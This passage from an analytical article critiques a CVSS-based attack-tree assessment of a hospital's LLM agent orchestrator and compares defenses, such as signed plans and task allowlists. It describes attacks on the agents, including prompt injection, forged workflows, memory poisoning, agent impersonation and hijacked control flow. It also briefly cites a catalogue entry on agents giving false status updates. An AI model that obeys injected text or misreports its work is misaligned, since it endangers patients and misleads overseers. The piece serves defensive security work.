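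7. The total is 7.48 before rounding, and CVSS rounds up to 7.5, which it classes as high.

In this formula, the maximum exploitability score for a network attack is 3.89. Prompt injection and the attack it ties with at 7.5 both reach that maximum, so their scores can't reflect any further difference in exploitability.

### What the four sets of defenses achieve

Nagaraja and Bahsi represent a defense as a change to one or more factors. In their model, mutual authentication between services raises the privileges an attacker needs from none to an administrator's. Separate memories with write permissions and signed workflow files each raise an attack's complexity to high and the privileges needed to those of an ordinary account. The researchers chose these values by judgment and did not measure them on a running system.

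The table applies the changes to each way into the workflow. The signing result assumes that the attack still needs a user's help.

| Way into the workflow | No defenses | Two ways protected | All three protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing integrity checks | 2.84 | 2.84 | 1.18 |
| Weak authentication | 3.89 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Unvalidated shared memory | 3.89 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Easiest way in, E(P) | 3.89 | 2.84 | 1.62 |

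A hospital that fixes only authentication or only shared memory does not improve its score, because an attacker can still use the other weakness, which scores 3.89.

The remaining controls for the execution step are lists of permitted tasks, signed plans, an enforced task order, integrity checks at hand-offs and signed agent responses. Together they reduce E(V) to 1.62, which corresponds to an attack that is highly complex and requires an ordinary account. The attacker can choose among four manipulations, from task injection to impersonating an agent, so by the maximum rule this reduction requires a defense against all four.

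| Defense set | E(P) | E(V) | Path | Total | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Two of the three ways in | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| All three ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Execution only | 3.89 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| All ways in, and execution | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

Protecting all three entry points lowers E(V) to 2.22, even without execution controls, because two of the three then have high complexity and the majority rule makes the overall rating high.

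Combining both kinds of defense doesn't lower the score further, because the path's score uses only the lower of E(P) and E(V), which are equal. To reduce it, the hospital would have to strengthen the weakest part of a layer it already has. For example, if writing to shared memory required an administrator's account, E(P) would fall to 1.23 and the total to 4.9.

Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a way to avoid spending twice on the same reduction. But a minimum is a poor model of two barriers in a row. Suppose each barrier stops 90% of attacks and the two fail independently. One barrier alone lets through 10 attacks in 100, while both together let through one. CVSS scores are not probabilities, so the method cannot represent this benefit. A second layer also helps when the first doesn't apply, as with an employee who already has access to the orchestrator. An enforced task order can also catch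 an accidentally skipped allergy lookup, which better authentication cannot. However, the layers are not fully independent, because both rely on signing keys.

The cost levels run from 1 to 4 and combine engineering work, infrastructure, maintenance and disruption for users. Nagaraja and Bahsi put a list of permitted tool calls at level 1 or 2 and mutual authentication across all services at level 3. The table shows the range of levels among the controls in each set, not their total cost. Using every control therefore has the same range as protecting all the ways in, although it clearly costs more. With that caveat, protecting execution looks like better value than protecting two of the three ways in, because it has the same cost range and a lower score.

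### How closely do the stand-ins resemble an orchestrator?

| Weakness in the orchestrator | Stand-in | Software it affects | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing integrity checks | CVE-2025-59334 | Linkr, a file delivery tool | Similar mechanism, different software |
| Weak authentication | CVE-2025-46801 | Pgpool-II, database software | Similar result, different software |
| Unvalidated shared memory | CVE-2023-29374 | LangChain, a library for LLM applications | Related software, different flaw |

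Linkr downloads the files listed in a manifest. According to *CVE-2025-59334* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, versions up to 2.0.0 do not verify the manifest, so an attacker can add a malicious file to the list. An orchestrator that runs a forged plan is quite similar, except that it runs plans automatically, whereas a Linkr user has to run a command first. That requirement accounts for the lower exploitability rating of 2.8 in cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-59334* (2025), which reproduces the rating from the US National Vulnerability Database.

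This difference accounts for the entire benefit of partial hardening. After two of the ways in are protected, the easiest one left is missing integrity checks, with an exploitability score of 2.84. If that attack needed no user, its exploitability score would be 3.89 and the overall score would stay at 7.5. The Langflow flaw that let anonymous callers submit their own workflow is a closer match, and it needed no click from a legitimate user. However, it became public only in the month the CVSS assessment appeared.

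The Pgpool-II flaw lets an attacker log in as any user and read or alter the database, according to *CVE-2025-46801* (2025) from CERT.hr, Croatia's national computer emergency team. Its exploitability score is the maximum, which CERT.hr rounds to 3.9. However, *CVE-2025-46801* (2025), an advisory from the database company EDB, lists combinations of settings that the attack requires. One combination involves five conditions, including how the software stores the victim's password. Nagaraja and Bahsi define high complexity as a need for specific timing or configuration, so this flaw might qualify under their definition, although its official complexity rating is low.

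LangChain is the only stand-in built for language models, but its flaw has little to do with shared memory. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the official record, describes a prompt injection that makes LangChain's mathematics component run an attacker's code. Intruder's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) gives its exploitability as 3.9. So one of the two entry routes behind the maximum score for orchestration errors is itself a prompt injection, which weakens the comparison between the two attacks.

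CVE-2025-67644, the LangGraph flaw that lets attackers forge saved checkpoints, would have been a better match, but it also requires special conditions. morphic explains in *The Runtime Is the Bug* that the researchers attacked applications that used a vulnerable storage component and let outsiders control a filter on the agent's history. Some installations were probably never at risk.

The total is sensitive to these choices. If the Pgpool-II flaw counted as high complexity and the shared-memory flaw required an ordinary account, the three ways in would score 2.84, 2.22 and 2.84. The branch would then start at 6.5 instead of 7.5, before the hospital had added any defenses. The method also tends to produce high scores. When several published vulnerabilities could represent a step, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the most exploitable one, and they also use the highest score among alternative steps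 in the tree.

### Coarse weights and a majority vote

With impact fixed and the attacker on the network, the formula can produce only ten exploitability values. It also gives the same weight to some very different obstacles. Requiring an ordinary account, a user's click or access to a neighbouring network replaces a factor of 0.85 with 0.62, and any one of them reduces the total from 7.5 to 6.5.

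Four of the five attacks on medical procedures score 7.5, and the fifth, interception of web traffic, scores 5.9. All five have the same impact rating, so the scores don't reflect the difference between a missed stroke and a recoverable mix-up. The goal-driven assessment rates the impact of these 5 and 3. Each score also counts only one kind of damage. If an intruder changed the advice and also copied the patient's record, damage to both integrity and confidentiality would be high, and the standard formula would give 9.1.

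A more serious defect of the majority rule is that it can lower the total score while leaving an attack just as easy. Suppose the hospital signs its workflow files and separates its memories but leaves the orchestrator's interface without proper authentication. Two of the three ways in now have high complexity, so the rule gives the execution step high complexity too. E(V) falls to 2.22 and the total to 5.9. Yet a stranger can still enter through the unprotected interface, where E(V) is 3.89, and carry out the attack as before. This arrangement also scores lower than fixing authentication and shared memory, which gives a total of 6.5.

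The rule can also lower a system's score when the system has more weaknesses. A branch with one easy way in scores 7.5. If developers add two difficult ways in, most of the ways in are now difficult and the score drops to 5.9, even though the attacker can still use the easy one. A safer rule would use the complexity of the way in that the attacker would choose.

Ties cause a similar problem. Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative to treat a tie as high complexity, but higher complexity lowers the risk score. An assessor who wanted to avoid underestimating a risk would treat a tie as low complexity. Ties can occur in a branch with two preconditions, but not in the orchestration branch, which has three.

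Neither paper reports that experts have checked its ratings. Nagaraja and Bahsi planned to ask healthcare and security professionals for feedback on the method and results of the goal-driven assessment. The CVSS assessment does not include such a review. Expert review would be particularly useful for the effects of each defense, since a specialist in hospital systems could judge whether separate memories make an attack as much harder as the ratings suggest.

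Nagaraja and Bahsi anticipate part of this criticism. They describe the scores as "primarily a ranking and comparison tool" and warn against treating two attacks with the same score as equivalent. They think the useful results are the change in score after a defense is applied and the tree itself, which engineers can use to see where to work. They also expect the newer CVSS 4.0 to distinguish better between attacks on language models, because version 3.1 cannot represent features such as recursive loops between agents.

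This is a reasonable defense of the trees, which show every assumption and would be useful even without numbers. It is less convincing for the comparison of defenses, because the stand-ins and the majority rule affect the changes in the score as well as the totals. The result that holds up best is that, under the maximum rule, protecting one way in achieves little if another remains just as easy.

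### The same attacks in OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS

Nagaraja and Bahsi drew their list of attacks partly from MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue that sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal and technique. They added entries from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications and conventional threats such as stolen passwords.

OWASP also has a separate list of threats to agents, which divides orchestration errors among several entries. Memory poisoning, impersonation and poisoned messages between agents each have their own entry. Task injection could fall under manipulation of an agent's goals or misuse of its tools. AIMultiple, an industry research site whose numbering appears to follow OWASP's, describes threat T7 as misaligned and deceptive behaviour, including false status updates. Control-flow hijacking also produces false status reports, but it is a different threat because an outsider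 writes the report and the agent passes it on honestly.

These catalogues are better than the trees for checking whether a hospital has forgotten a type of attack, because they cover many systems and have many contributors. They are less useful for deciding where to put a defense. "Memory poisoning", for example, could mean an outsider exploiting an open interface, a user planting records through ordinary questions, or a tool returning text that the pipeline saves. Authentication would stop only the outsider. A hospital could use the catalogues to collect possible attacks and a tree to work out how they combine.

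### Which controls first?

Under the maximum rule, the overall risk to medical procedures equals the highest individual threat score, so lowering the orchestration score alone does not reduce it. If orchestration errors fall to 5.3, an attacker can still use prompt injection, session mismanagement or model tampering, each scored at 7.5. Basic protection against all four threats is therefore worth more than a second layer of protection against one of them.

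For prompt injection, Nagaraja and Bahsi calculate the following.

| Defense set | Total | Cost level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | None |
| Protect users' devices | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five ways of reaching the prompt | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Filter and separate untrusted text | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five ways and require human approval | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Separating instructions from untrusted text is one of the easiest controls to implement in either table (level 1), so there is little reason to postpone it.

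For the orchestrator, the first step should probably be to close interfaces that accept requests without proper authentication, even though the scores favor execution controls. Weak authentication appears in all three of Nagaraja and Bahsi's trees, and attackers have repeatedly exploited it on real orchestration servers. Execution controls also lower the score to 5.3 only if they survive a break-in, a dependency that the tree does not represent. Removing the server from the public internet and installing updates promptly would give some of the benefit of mutual authentication while the hospital prepares to introduce it.

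The next priority is a few fixed checks outside the orchestrator, starting with the allergy rule and a list of permitted tasks. These checks address the manipulations most directly connected to harm, and they work against ordinary malfunctions as well as attacks. Permission rules for memory should come at the same stage if users share one memory, but can wait if each user has their own. Signing every plan, hand-off and agent response takes more work across teams, so it makes sense to do that later, starting with stored workflow files that rarely change.

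Human approval has the highest cost level, 4, because it needs staff for as long as the assistant is in use. In the prompt-injection table, it does not lower the score once the other defenses are in place. It is still justified for actions that the hospital cannot undo, where impact matters more than exploitability.

A hospital that chose controls by score alone would leave out logging and anomaly alerts. Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude both from the calculation because neither makes any attack harder, although they recognise that faster detection limits the damage. A hospital should still start logging as soon as the assistant goes into use, because it cannot later recreate the records it needs to find affected patients.
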